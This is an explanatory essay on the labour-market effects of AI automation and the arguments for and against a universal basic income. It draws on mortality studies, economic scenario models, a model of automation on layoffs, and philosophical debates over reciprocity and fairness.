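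In the year after displacement, these men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly but was still 10 to 15 per cent after 20 years. If that increase were permanent, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The absolute risk at that age is still low. If 4 in 1,000 men would normally die in a year, 6 to 8 would die in the year after displacement.

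Firms may lay off their least healthy workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left. The results were consistent with job loss itself increasing deaths. Lower average earnings could account for 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run increase, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 per cent. So most of the lasting harm may come from lost income, which is different from the loss of status that Jahoda described.

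Studies in countries with stronger welfare states have also found more deaths after job loss. Chan and colleagues report a Danish study of plant closures in which mortality was 79 per cent higher in the year of job loss and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) estimates that sudden firm closures in the Netherlands raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found that a man's job loss also increases his partner's risk of death.

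These figures may overstate the effects of office automation. Pennsylvania was in a severe recession in the early 1980s, and the men had lost jobs they had reason to expect to keep. An insurer could automate clerical work without laying anyone off by not replacing clerks who retire.

### Lost income, lost work and lost choice

An unemployed person has lost income, work and the choice of whether to work. Other groups have lost only some of these, so comparing them with the unemployed helps show which losses matter.

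| Group | Income | Paid work | Choice | What studies find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Falls | None | No | Lower life satisfaction and worse health |
| People who choose to retire | Usually falls | None | Yes | Wellbeing mostly holds up |
| People forced to retire | Usually falls | None | No | Wellbeing declines, much as in unemployment |
| Lottery winners | Rises | Most keep it | Yes | 85 to 89 per cent keep working |
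| People with very short working weeks | Often low | Some | Varies | Mental health close to that of full-time workers |

Retirement shows that people can do well without a job. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, wellbeing changed little for about 70 per cent of retirees, fell and then recovered for 25 per cent, and improved for 5 per cent. But 20 to 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced out, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. Retirees have also had a full career and usually have a pension, so a clerk who loses a job at 35 can't expect the same experience.

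German research finds that unemployed people's life satisfaction rises when they reach retirement age and officially become pensioners, although their income and daily routine barely change. They did not choose to get older, so choice can't be the whole explanation. Part of the harm of unemployment must come from failing to do what society expects, because nobody expects them to have a job any more once they are pensioners. *The Social Norm to Work and the Well-Being* reports consistent results from European surveys, in which the wellbeing gap between long-term unemployed men and employed men was about 11 times the gap between retired and employed men.

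Studies of lottery winners are evidence that people value work for more than the pay, but weaker evidence than the high percentages who kept working suggest. The average prize in the Swedish study was under $400,000, too little for most people to live on for decades, and many winners used the money to take unpaid leave or cut their hours. But most winners in one American study also kept working, and their average prize was $7.2 million.

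A little paid work may provide much of the mental health benefit of a full-time job. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used British data on almost 85,000 people from 2009 to 2018 to track how each person's mental health changed with their working hours. When unemployed people started working one to eight hours a week, men's scores improved by 1.11 points on a 36-point scale and women's by 0.93. For those who moved into jobs of 36 to 40 hours, the gains were 1.78 and 1.16 points. The difference between the short and full weeks is within the margin of error for both sexes.

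The study by Kamerāde and colleagues adjusted for household income, so it measures what work provides apart from money. The exceptions were men who had been neither working nor looking for work, who improved clearly only above 32 hours a week, and women's life satisfaction, which rose clearly only at 20 to 24. Still, the study found no single number of hours best for everyone. If automation halves the work in an office, halving everyone's hours would probably protect mental health better than dismissing half the staff, provided that people could live on the pay.

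### Where experienced workers will come from

Automating routine tasks could also leave too few experienced workers later. The argument has three premises: beginners learn by doing routine tasks, employers will still need experienced people, and employers won't pay for enough training once those tasks are gone.

The last premise depends on who pays for training. Suppose a trainee claims adjuster earns $45,000 a year and does routine work worth $40,000, so training costs the insurer $5,000 a year. If software can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only $5,000 and the annual cost of training rises to $40,000. After five years the insurer has spent $200,000 on someone a rival can hire away. Every insurer would benefit from a supply of trained adjusters, but each would prefer that another insurer pay to train them.

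The shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose an insurer needs 100 experienced adjusters and five retire each year. Training takes five years and half of all trainees leave before finishing, so the insurer must hire ten trainees a year to replace the retirees. If it hires only five, it will still have 100 experienced adjusters for the first five years. The shortfall will then grow by 2.5 adjusters a year, and after another ten years the insurer will be missing a quarter of its experienced staff.

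This delay makes the argument hard to test now. Irwin and Brown's *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* reports a warning that young workers could lose the chance to gain experience. The fall in entry-level hiring is consistent with that warning, but it shows only that fewer people are starting. Employment data do not yet show a shortage of experienced staff.

Autor and Thompson are among those who reply that employers can redesign training. Repetition is an inefficient way to learn, and trainees could instead work through old disputed claims chosen for what they teach, with AI playing the claimant. The customer support study offers some encouragement, because the least experienced agents gained most from the AI tool and the researchers found signs that agents learned from it. But those agents still did the work themselves, so the result does not carry over to jobs in which AI does the whole task. Redesign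 also does not remove the cost of training.

Another reply is that there will be no shortage of experienced adjusters if AI can soon do their work too. That would be good for insurers but would leave young people worse off, because they would lose the career as well as the training.

### Who bears the change

Women hold a large share of the clerical jobs that AI can most easily do. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that jobs in its most exposed category make up 9.6 per cent of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5 per cent of men's.

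Losing a job appears to hurt men more than women. In the studies that report results by sex, Gedikli and colleagues found a wellbeing gap of 0.72 standard deviations for unemployed men and 0.48 for unemployed women, possibly because men face a stronger social expectation to have a job. But about 9.6 of every 100 working women hold exposed jobs, compared with 3.5 of every 100 working men. If the same fraction of those jobs disappeared for both sexes, the total loss of wellbeing per 100 workers would be about 1.8 times as large among women (9.6 × 0.48 compared with 3.5 × 0.72).

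Young people lose out mainly through jobs they never get. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that unemployment early in life can lower wellbeing long after people find work. Researchers disagree about how general this is. A recent American study cast doubt on whether this lasting effect exists, while a German study using the same methods found effects that lasted at least five years.

The effect of losing routine work also depends on where people live, because one call centre can employ a large share of a small town's workers. If a centre with 800 staff closes in a town with 10,000 jobs, the town loses 8 per cent of its jobs. In a city with 500,000 jobs, the same closure removes 0.16 per cent, and the staff have many more employers to apply to.

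British research in the DeepMind review found that unemployment does less psychological harm where many others are also unemployed, presumably because there is less stigma. But deaths after job loss rise more where local unemployment is high, and people who still have jobs may feel less secure. The villagers of Marienthal found that less stigma did not make up for having nowhere else to work.

The largest concentrations of such work are abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres and back offices, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024. Public support may affect how badly these workers would fare if they lost their jobs. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Most Filipino call centre workers could count on even less support than the Americans.

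## The argument from automation to a basic income

Losing a job costs people pay, status and a structured day, and a UBI would replace only some of the pay. The argument that governments should introduce one because of AI has four premises:

1. AI will displace many workers.
2. The loss of work will last.
3. Existing benefits will not make up for the lost income.
4. Unconditional cash for everyone will make up for it better than help aimed at the people who lose work.

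The argument needs all four. If displaced workers soon find similar jobs, for example, temporary help is enough.

### How many workers AI will displace

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. Tawil cites a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with a July 2026 essay by Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who found that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Both could be right, since Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. But unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, so nearly all of the predicted rise would have to come in the last three and a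 half years of that period.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, built for Anthropic, of how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy in 2030. Its main inputs are how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it automates a task instead of helping a worker, and how many new tasks it creates for people. The model also assumes that moving from an office job to, say, electrical work is slow and difficult.

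| United States in 2030 | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | AI matters about as much as the internet did | AI can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI | AI does almost half of today's knowledge work and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
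| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income of workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Total income of capital owners | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

The unemployment rates for the two larger scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The last two rows are the GDP figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* multiplied by the shares going to labour and capital. Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario, so almost all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in knowledge work than they would be without AI, and 34 per cent higher in other occupations.

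Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of around 5 per cent. About a tenth of respondents gave answers consistent with the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

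The consulting firm McKinsey expects many workers to change jobs but no overall shortage of jobs. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation could reduce American demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. About 11 million people, or 7 per cent of employees, might have to change occupation. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how much that reduces demand for labour.

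Eleven million in a decade is 1.1 million a year, which is fewer than the roughly 1.6 million workers, about 1 per cent of the total, whom American employers laid off or discharged in October 2026 alone. But many people who lose a job find another in the same occupation, and these workers could not. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths. Most growing jobs also require a credential.

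McKinsey's forecast depends heavily on the 40 million new jobs. Some would come from caring for an ageing population, and some from building data centres and other infrastructure. McKinsey also expects jobs of kinds that nobody can yet describe, because earlier technologies created new kinds of work. If only 30 million jobs appeared, the surplus would become a shortage of 6 million.

Tawil sorts forecasters into three camps according to when they expect AI to do most work tasks reliably and how many new jobs they expect it to create:

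- **The alarmed**, including Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to do most white-collar tasks within about ten years and doubt that enough new jobs will appear.
- **The patient**, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take decades, because AI makes unpredictable mistakes and organisations adapt slowly.
- **The excited**, including the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes. Tawil also puts Autor here, although he describes this outcome as possible and does not predict it.

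The patient camp's point about mistakes is stronger than it first appears. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time but nobody can tell which 1 per cent is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Tawil's evidence from early 2026 on what AI can do was mixed. Expert judges rated an AI model's work at least as good as a professional's on 83 per cent of the office tasks in one test, but in another the best system completed only about 4 per cent of long freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved greatly since then, so the camp's doubts about capability are now weaker, and the case for slow change rests mostly on reliability and adoption.

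So far, the evidence supports only a weak form of the premise, and mass displacement is still a forecast. Private employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason.

### Whether the loss will last

Studies of mass layoffs are good evidence that some people lose earnings for decades, but they do not show that AI will permanently reduce the total amount of paid work.

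Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment rises because people who leave knowledge work need time to find other jobs. Once everyone has adjusted, all workers in the model earn the same wage, which AI typically raises. But this result depends on leaving out advanced robots, which could take over the electrical and construction work that displaced office workers move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The model probably also understates individual losses, because it assumes that a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns the full wage of an experienced one.

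A UBI suits a permanent loss of work better than a temporary one. People who expect to return to work in six months still have the rent or mortgage they took on while earning their old wage. They need a large payment for a short time, which is what unemployment insurance provides. A UBI would give them a smaller payment that continues long after they have found a job.

If the work never returns, these advantages are reversed. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) argues that paying people in proportion to their old wages becomes harder to justify when displacement lasts for years, and suggests that benefits should then move towards the same basic amount for everyone. Requiring people to look for work also achieves little if there are few jobs to find, and a reduction in labour supply matters less if employers need fewer workers.

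The case for a basic income also depends on how many people lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a government pays $12,000 a year to each of 100 adults, at a cost of $1.2 million before any is recovered through tax. If five of them have lost their jobs to AI, they receive 5 per cent of the money, so paying everyone is a poor way to reach them. If 40 have, they receive 40 per cent, and paying everyone is more reasonable.

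Nobody can be sure at the start whether a loss of work will be temporary. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, therefore proposes two programmes. One would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The other would pay everyone a small dividend from a tax on the digital sector, which governments could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. Governments would not have to predict whether the loss will last, and the dividend would give them a working payment system before they needed to make large payments. However, taxpayers would fund a universal programme that might prove unnecessary.

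### Whether existing benefits will cover it

This premise is stronger in the United States, where unemployment insurance is brief and excludes new graduates, than in Germany, where means-tested support is available after unemployment insurance runs out.

American benefits could also be slow to arrive. Anthropic notes that many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which struggled with the number of claims during the pandemic. States took months to introduce emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars in error.

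Governments could also have trouble paying for benefits, because they generally tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose they take 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of capital income (both rates are hypothetical). In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy would be 32 per cent larger than without AI, but at these rates tax revenue would be only about 20 per cent larger. Governments would have more money for benefits, but unemployment would be nearly 12 per cent.

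These gaps show that existing benefits are inadequate, but governments could fill them without a UBI. Anthropic proposes extending unemployment insurance automatically if unemployment reaches about 10 per cent. Governments would then also make monthly payments to people whose insurance had run out and to new workers who had searched for a job without success. These payments would help the graduates whom the present system leaves out. Generous benefits might discourage people from looking for work, but research cited by Anthropic found that longer benefits had little such effect during the Great Recession and the pandemic.

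### Whether to pay everyone

A common argument for a universal basic income (UBI) is that governments can't tell whom AI has displaced. A UBI avoids this problem because nobody has to prove why they lost a job or never got one.

But ordinary unemployment benefits don't require proof that AI caused the job loss either. A government could help everyone who is out of work without paying people who have kept their jobs. This would still miss people whose hours or wages have fallen. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job, could help some of them. Supporters of a UBI can reply that each new programme has rules that some people narrowly fail to meet.

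The size of the payment matters as much as who is eligible. A payment of $1,000 a month would replace a third of the take-home pay of the Texas customer service representative described earlier. With the same budget, a programme limited to people without work could pay each of them far more. Whether the larger payments are worth the extra forms, delays and mistaken refusals depends on how well the programme is run and how many people need it.

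This premise has the least support. Little in the current labour market suggests that a universal payment would help displaced workers more than improved unemployment insurance and payments for new workers who can't find a job. The case for a universal payment would be stronger if a large part of the population had no prospect of work.

### What AI company leaders and their critics propose

The leaders of AI companies hold different positions on UBI, although they are often described as supporters. Amodei's company, Anthropic, gives it only conditional support. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces a framework with different policies for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and above any historical peak. UBI appears only in the last group, as one of several ways to redistribute income that may become necessary. The company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific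 policies" for that situation.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once favoured regular cash payments but has moved towards giving people a share in the ownership of AI. The difference matters if profits grow much faster than wages, because the value of a share would rise with profits, while a cash payment would rise only if a government increased it.

Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", with AI and robots producing so much that everyone can live well. This is more a prediction about how rich society will be than a policy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the country is almost a third richer but workers as a group earn no more, so abundance alone would not give a high income to people who own no shares.

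These leaders have an interest in the debate, because predictions that AI will replace most workers also advertise how powerful their products are, and the promise of a future income may make rapid automation more acceptable to the public. This interest is a reason to examine their forecasts carefully, but it does not make the argument for a UBI wrong.

Many economists reject the argument that automation justifies a UBI, but for different reasons. Those in Tawil's patient camp think large new programmes would be premature. Those in the excited camp think the main task is to help displaced workers move into new jobs. Tawil recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and short training courses, which would be useful whichever camp is right.

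A person can also accept that AI may eliminate millions of jobs and still oppose UBI. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that governments should steer AI towards improving jobs and create new jobs where AI destroys them. This argument depends on the judgement that contributing through work is essential to human dignity. Someone who shares that judgement could still support a UBI alongside job creation, but the two policies would compete for money.

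### Why companies might automate too much

The four-premise argument takes the amount of automation as given. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition makes companies automate more than is good even for their own profits. When a company replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, and other companies bear most of the lost sales.

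Their model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm saves s on every job it automates, and every displaced worker spends ℓ less on the industry's products. The industry shares its total sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Each further job is also harder to automate, at a rate set by k. The shares of jobs that firms automate are

chosen by each firm = (s − ℓ/N) / k

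best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

If s = 0.3, ℓ = 0.2, k = 1 and N = 10, each firm automates 28% of its jobs, although 10% would be best for the firms jointly. Suppose each firm has 100 workers who earn $50,000. Automating a job saves $15,000 a year and reduces the industry's sales by $10,000, of which the firm itself loses $1,000. Fitting AI into the business costs about $500 more for each job than for the one before. For the 28th job this cost is $14,000, so the saving only just covers the cost and the $1,000 in lost sales.

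The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes, compared with no automation by anyone.

| | The other nine firms automate 10 jobs each | The other nine firms automate 28 jobs each |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 10 jobs | +$25,000 | −$137,000 |
| This firm automates 28 jobs | +$106,000 | −$56,000 |

Each of the ten firms makes $81,000 more by automating 28 jobs than by automating 10, whatever its rivals do. All ten therefore automate 28 jobs and lose $56,000 each, when they could have gained $25,000 each if all had automated only 10. An agreement to stop at 10 would not last, because every firm would profit from breaking it.

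A UBI would soften the losses without changing this choice. If it adds $200,000 to each firm's yearly sales, every figure in the table rises by that amount, but automating 28 jobs still pays $81,000 more than automating 10. Firms therefore displace just as many workers, though those workers have more to live on. If the higher profits attract new firms to the industry, automation could even increase, because each firm would bear a smaller share of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this result applies to the kind of UBI in their model, not necessarily to every design.

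Payments that go only to displaced workers reduce the problem because they replace some of the lost spending. If such payments cut the loss per worker from $10,000 to $5,000, each firm would automate 29 jobs, and the number per firm that is best for all the firms together would rise from 10 to 20. The excess would fall from 18 jobs to 9, mainly because each displacement would do less damage. The paper's preferred solution is a tax on automation. In this example, a tax of $9,000 on each automated job would make each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose, so it would automate only 10 jobs.

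The model leaves out some spending that could make the problem smaller. Its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The excess in this example would disappear if they spent at least two-thirds of what they saved through automation. The model also omits what AI suppliers and their staff spend out of the $35,000 a year that firms pay for each worker replaced.

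The treatment of prices is a bigger weakness. Firms in the basic model always sell the same quantity, so lower spending only reduces prices. Customers get the same goods for less money, but the model ignores this gain because it measures welfare by wages and profits in dollars. The paper acknowledges a similar omission when it considers more productive AI. The model also leaves out central banks, which could cut interest rates if spending fell too far.

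Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that other simplifications in the model understate the problem. For example, it leaves out the way layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. They suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, and accept that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. In late 2026 American layoffs were near a historic low and workers' share of income was at a record low, which is not the pattern the model predicts. The model describes something that could go wrong if displacement became much faster.

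### How funding changes the effect on inequality

Even if a UBI doesn't slow automation, it could share out the gains. Growiec and colleagues find that whether it does depends mainly on who pays for it. On its own, a UBI doesn't change inequality by their measure, because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the gaps between people unchanged. If one person has $20,000 and another has $80,000, giving each $12,000 leaves a gap of $60,000. But the ratio of their incomes falls from 4 to about 2.9, so inequality would fall by measures based on ratios.

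Suppose both people earn $20,000 in wages and the richer one receives another $60,000 from shares. The two payments cost $24,000 in total.

| How the government raises $24,000 | Poorer person's final income | Richer person's final income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% tax on wages | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 24% tax on all income | $27,200 | $72,800 | $45,600 |
| 40% tax on income from shares | $32,000 | $68,000 | $36,000 |

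With the tax on wages, both people pay $12,000 and get it back, so the UBI leaves their incomes unchanged. The tax on share income reduces the gap between them most. It would also become more important if AI could do all essential work, because wages would make up a shrinking part of national income and taxing them would raise little money.

Growiec and colleagues also compare taxing capital with taxing AI services, for example through a charge based on how much text models process. A tax on AI services could reduce inequality more at first, because few people own the leading AI companies. In their model, however, AI software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns only a tiny share of income, while the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce. A tax on AI services would then raise too little to fund a UBI, while a tax on chips, robots and other capital would still raise enough.

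The payment also has to grow. If the economy grew by 15 per cent a year, the rate it reaches by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario, it would be about four times as large after ten years. A UBI fixed at $12,000 would then be worth about a quarter as much relative to average income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a UBI could reduce inequality permanently if governments funded it from taxes on capital and raised it in line with capital income. They expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases, and to move their capital abroad unless countries coordinate their taxes.

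## Whether it is fair to pay people who do not work

A UBI would pay some people who can work but choose not to, however governments fund it. Its defenders therefore have to explain why society owes those people anything, and the oldest explanation starts with land.

### A share of what nobody made

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the 1790s, Thomas Paine argued that the earth belonged to everybody before anyone farmed it. A farmer who clears and drains a field creates the improvement but not the land. Since nobody can separate the two, Paine thought the farmer should keep the field but owe the community a "ground-rent". The rent would fund payments to rich and poor alike, which Paine called "a right, and not a charity".

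Paine proposed paying everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He estimated England's property at £1.3 billion and assumed that all of it passed to heirs once every 30 years, or about £43.3 million a year. An inheritance tax of 10 per cent, or 20 per cent where there were no direct heirs, would raise about £5.7 million a year.

Allègre (2024), in *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*, estimates that the £15 payment Paine proposed was about two-thirds of an average year's pay. But if the government had shared the revenue from Paine's tax equally among England's roughly 7.5 million people, each would have received about 15 shillings a year, or 3 per cent of average pay. Paine's principle supports a universal payment, but his fund could not have given everyone enough to live on. His contemporary Thomas Spence replied that if the land belongs to everyone, so does all the rent.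 Spence wanted parishes to take over land and housing, pay public expenses from the rents, and divide the rest equally.

### Real freedom and scarce jobs

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, the best-known modern defender of a UBI, argued in Boston Review (2000) that a just society gives people "real freedom", meaning both legal rights and the means to use them. A clerk with no savings has the right to quit and train as a nurse, but can't pay the rent while studying. Van Parijs wants to give the people who have least as much opportunity as possible, and thinks the highest UBI a country can sustain would do this best. He thinks it should be unconditional because the state should not favour one way of living over another.

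Like Paine, Van Parijs starts with things that their owners did not make, such as natural resources and inherited wealth. He accepts that taxing these would not pay for a large enough UBI, so he counts scarce jobs as a taxable resource too. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, because well-paid staff are more loyal and work harder. More people then want these posts than can have them, so the extra pay, which Van Parijs calls an employment rent, is partly a matter of luck.

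Suppose 100 people are equally able and willing to be claims adjusters, but there are only 80 jobs, each paying $60,000. If pay would have to fall to $50,000 for the number of applicants to match the number of jobs, each job includes a rent of $10,000. Sharing the total rent of $800,000 equally among all 100 people would give each of them $8,000. An adjuster would end up with $58,000, and someone without a job would have $8,000.

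No tax office can tell how much of a salary is rent, so Van Parijs settles for taxing income. Allègre agrees that employment rents are probably large enough to fund an adequate UBI, but doubts that governments can base real institutions on such an abstract idea. An income tax also takes some of the pay people earn for long hours or unpleasant work.

If automation left fewer good jobs than people able to do them, the case for sharing the value of those jobs would be stronger. But in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) doubt that robots will suddenly put tens of millions of people out of work, and they say their case does not depend on it.

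### The reciprocity objection

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in a 1988 footnote that people who surf all day off Malibu "would not be entitled to public funds", as *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) recounts. Van Parijs replied in 1991 with a paper called "Why Surfers Should be Fed", and the surfer has since stood for anyone who could work but chooses not to. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others."

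The political theorist Stuart White developed it into a fuller argument, which has three premises:

1. A UBI large enough to live on would need taxes on what people earn by working.
2. People who accept a share of what others produce owe a reasonable contribution in return, if they are able to make one.
3. A UBI would also go to people who are able to contribute and choose not to.

White concluded that these people would exploit the workers who support them. The argument concerns the terms on which people share what they produce together. It does not assume that work is good for people or that surfing is a bad way to live.

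White accepted that a UBI funded only from natural resources and past wealth would largely avoid the objection, but doubted that it could be big enough. He did not think that treating jobs as assets solved this problem. Unlike land, which can earn rent without its owner working, a job produces nothing unless somebody does it, so he thought that only people willing to do their part should share in what jobs produce.

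A surfer who doesn't work might offer to give up the UBI in return for owing society nothing. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, argues that this offer would succeed if reciprocity were only a duty to repay benefits. To keep the reciprocity objection, its supporters have to say that reciprocity also limits what other people owe, so that taxpayers need not share with those who won't contribute.

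### Care, inheritance and luck

One reply is that many people without paid jobs already contribute. Van Parijs asks how many people would surf all day, compared with the number who do useful unpaid work. Economists usually count looking after other people's children as work, but not looking after one's own. If two neighbours paid each other to look after each other's children, both would have jobs, but the children would get no more care than before. Van Parijs and Vanderborght consider a rule based on paid work unfair by its own standard, because it is biased against women.

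This reply is a better argument for broadening the definition of contribution than for paying the surfer. A "participation income" would pay anyone who worked, studied, volunteered or cared for someone. Van Parijs thinks it would be easier to pass than a UBI, but fears that officials would need intrusive powers to check how people spend their time.

Another reply is that the rule already has a large exception. Widerquist (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, points out that people who own enough land or shares can live without working, while everyone else must work or go without. A government could apply the rule to wealthy owners by making them do 40 hours of community service a week, but Widerquist expects most people to find that draconian. He argues that a society that exempts the heir should also exempt the surfer. Allègre responds that societies tolerate people living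 off rents because property rights are useful for other reasons, and that this doesn't justify creating more such people. Someone who objects to idle heirs could also support higher inheritance taxes without supporting a UBI.

The most far-reaching reply is that much of what workers are paid does not come from their own effort. Van Parijs quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that at least two-thirds of average American income came from the luck of being born in the United States. On this view, a tax on high wages takes back part of what workers received through luck. But nearly all Americans share this luck, so Simon's figure is a better argument for sharing with people in poorer countries than for sharing among Americans.

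People who own resources in common may still not be entitled to live off them without working. Van Parijs imagines castaways with equal claims to an island. The "Crazies" want to farm as much land as they can, while the "Lazies" prefer leisure. He argues that if the Crazies farm the Lazies' share, they should pay rent for it, and the Lazies may be able to live on that rent. Allègre objects that the Lazies can rest only because the Crazies work. If more land were discovered, the Lazies would own more but could become poorer, because the rent would fall. He suggests treating common resources like a tennis court shared by the residents of a building, who may play on it but not rent it out.

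Widerquist thinks that because private ownership of land removed people's option to live without working for others, society owes them enough to live on, whatever the land is worth. In Manhattan in 1500, a person could build a cabin and fish in the Hudson, but a homeless person there in 2000 could do neither. Allègre accepts that everyone should gain from living in a modern society, but says this does not settle whether help should come with mild conditions.

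White later changed his assessment in *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006). He concluded that the replies based on inherited assets and on the unfairness and lack of reciprocity in existing society together make a powerful answer to the exploitation objection, though there might still be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions.

### A surfer, a clerk and a parent

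The two sides disagree less about who deserves help than the argument over surfers suggests.

| | Surfer who refuses available work | Clerk whose occupation has gone | Parent caring for a small child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | None, by choice | Willing, but has lost the means | Unpaid care |
| Under a reciprocity rule | No payment | Payment while looking or retraining | Payment, if care counts |
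| Under Van Parijs's UBI | Full payment | Full payment | Full payment |

The surfer who chooses not to work is the hardest case for Van Parijs. He refers to the "moral ugliness of deliberately living at other people's expense", but defends people's legal right to do it. A voter who shares his dislike of free-riding may see no reason to fund people who live this way. In an essay published by BIEN, a supporter of basic income describes the social policy scholar David Piachaud's objection that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who choose unemployment and those forced into it.

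It can be hard to distinguish people who cannot find work from people who choose not to work. Suppose a 58-year-old clerk's job is automated, and the only other job on offer is a night shift in a warehouse 50 miles away. A clerk who turns it down is in one sense choosing not to work, but few people would compare that with choosing to surf all day. If benefits depend on willingness to work, officials have to decide which jobs are suitable, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

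Even a fairly accurate test could wrongly refuse many people. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 claimants could work but choose not to, and officials judge 90 per cent of cases correctly. They refuse 45 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 people who should be paid, so about two-thirds of the people refused deserved the money. Whether it is worse to pay the 50 or to refuse the 95 is a moral question, and supporters of reciprocity can reasonably prefer a more lenient test to no test.

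The parent has a strong claim under either approach, but a payment for carers would meet it without a UBI. A UBI would also pay the parent no more than the surfer, despite the work and expense of raising a child, unless the child received a payment too.

### When suitable jobs are missing

The reciprocity objection is weaker when there is too little suitable work. In *The Civic Minimum*, White (2003) argues that people have a duty to contribute only if their society's institutions are otherwise sufficiently just, which includes giving them a fair chance to do productive work. If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten of them can't meet a requirement to hold one. A surfer who stops looking for work also leaves a job for somebody who wants it.

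Part of the objection would still apply. A government could ask people to be willing to work, train or volunteer, even if it could not offer them all a job. It could also encourage employers to spread the remaining work among more people through shorter working weeks, so that fewer people depended on others.

A steep fall in labour's share of national income would weaken the objection more, because taxes on income from capital could then fund most of a UBI. White doubts whether taxes on wealth could raise enough, but that doubt would matter less if most national income went to owners of capital. Taxing capital would still take something from workers, since some of it would be savings from their wages.

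Unemployment in the United States is still low, so the objection to paying people who do not work largely holds there. It is much weaker in the case of a graduate whose chosen field has stopped hiring, or a clerk in a town whose call centre has closed.

### The power to refuse tedious work

Supporters also argue that a UBI would improve work for people who keep their jobs. Someone with no savings has to accept almost any offer, while the employer can usually wait. Widerquist traces this point to Adam Smith, who wrote that employers could hold out for a year or two but many workers could not last a week. A secure income would let workers wait too, so employers would have to make better offers for tedious or unpleasant work or do without workers.

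| Employer's response | Who gains | Who pays or loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Raises pay | Workers in the job | Customers, taxpayers or shareholders |
| Improves the work | Workers in the job | The employer, if the changes cost money |
| Automates the work | Software suppliers, and people glad to leave | Workers who wanted the job at the higher wage |
| Stops offering the service | Workers who have better options | People who relied on it |

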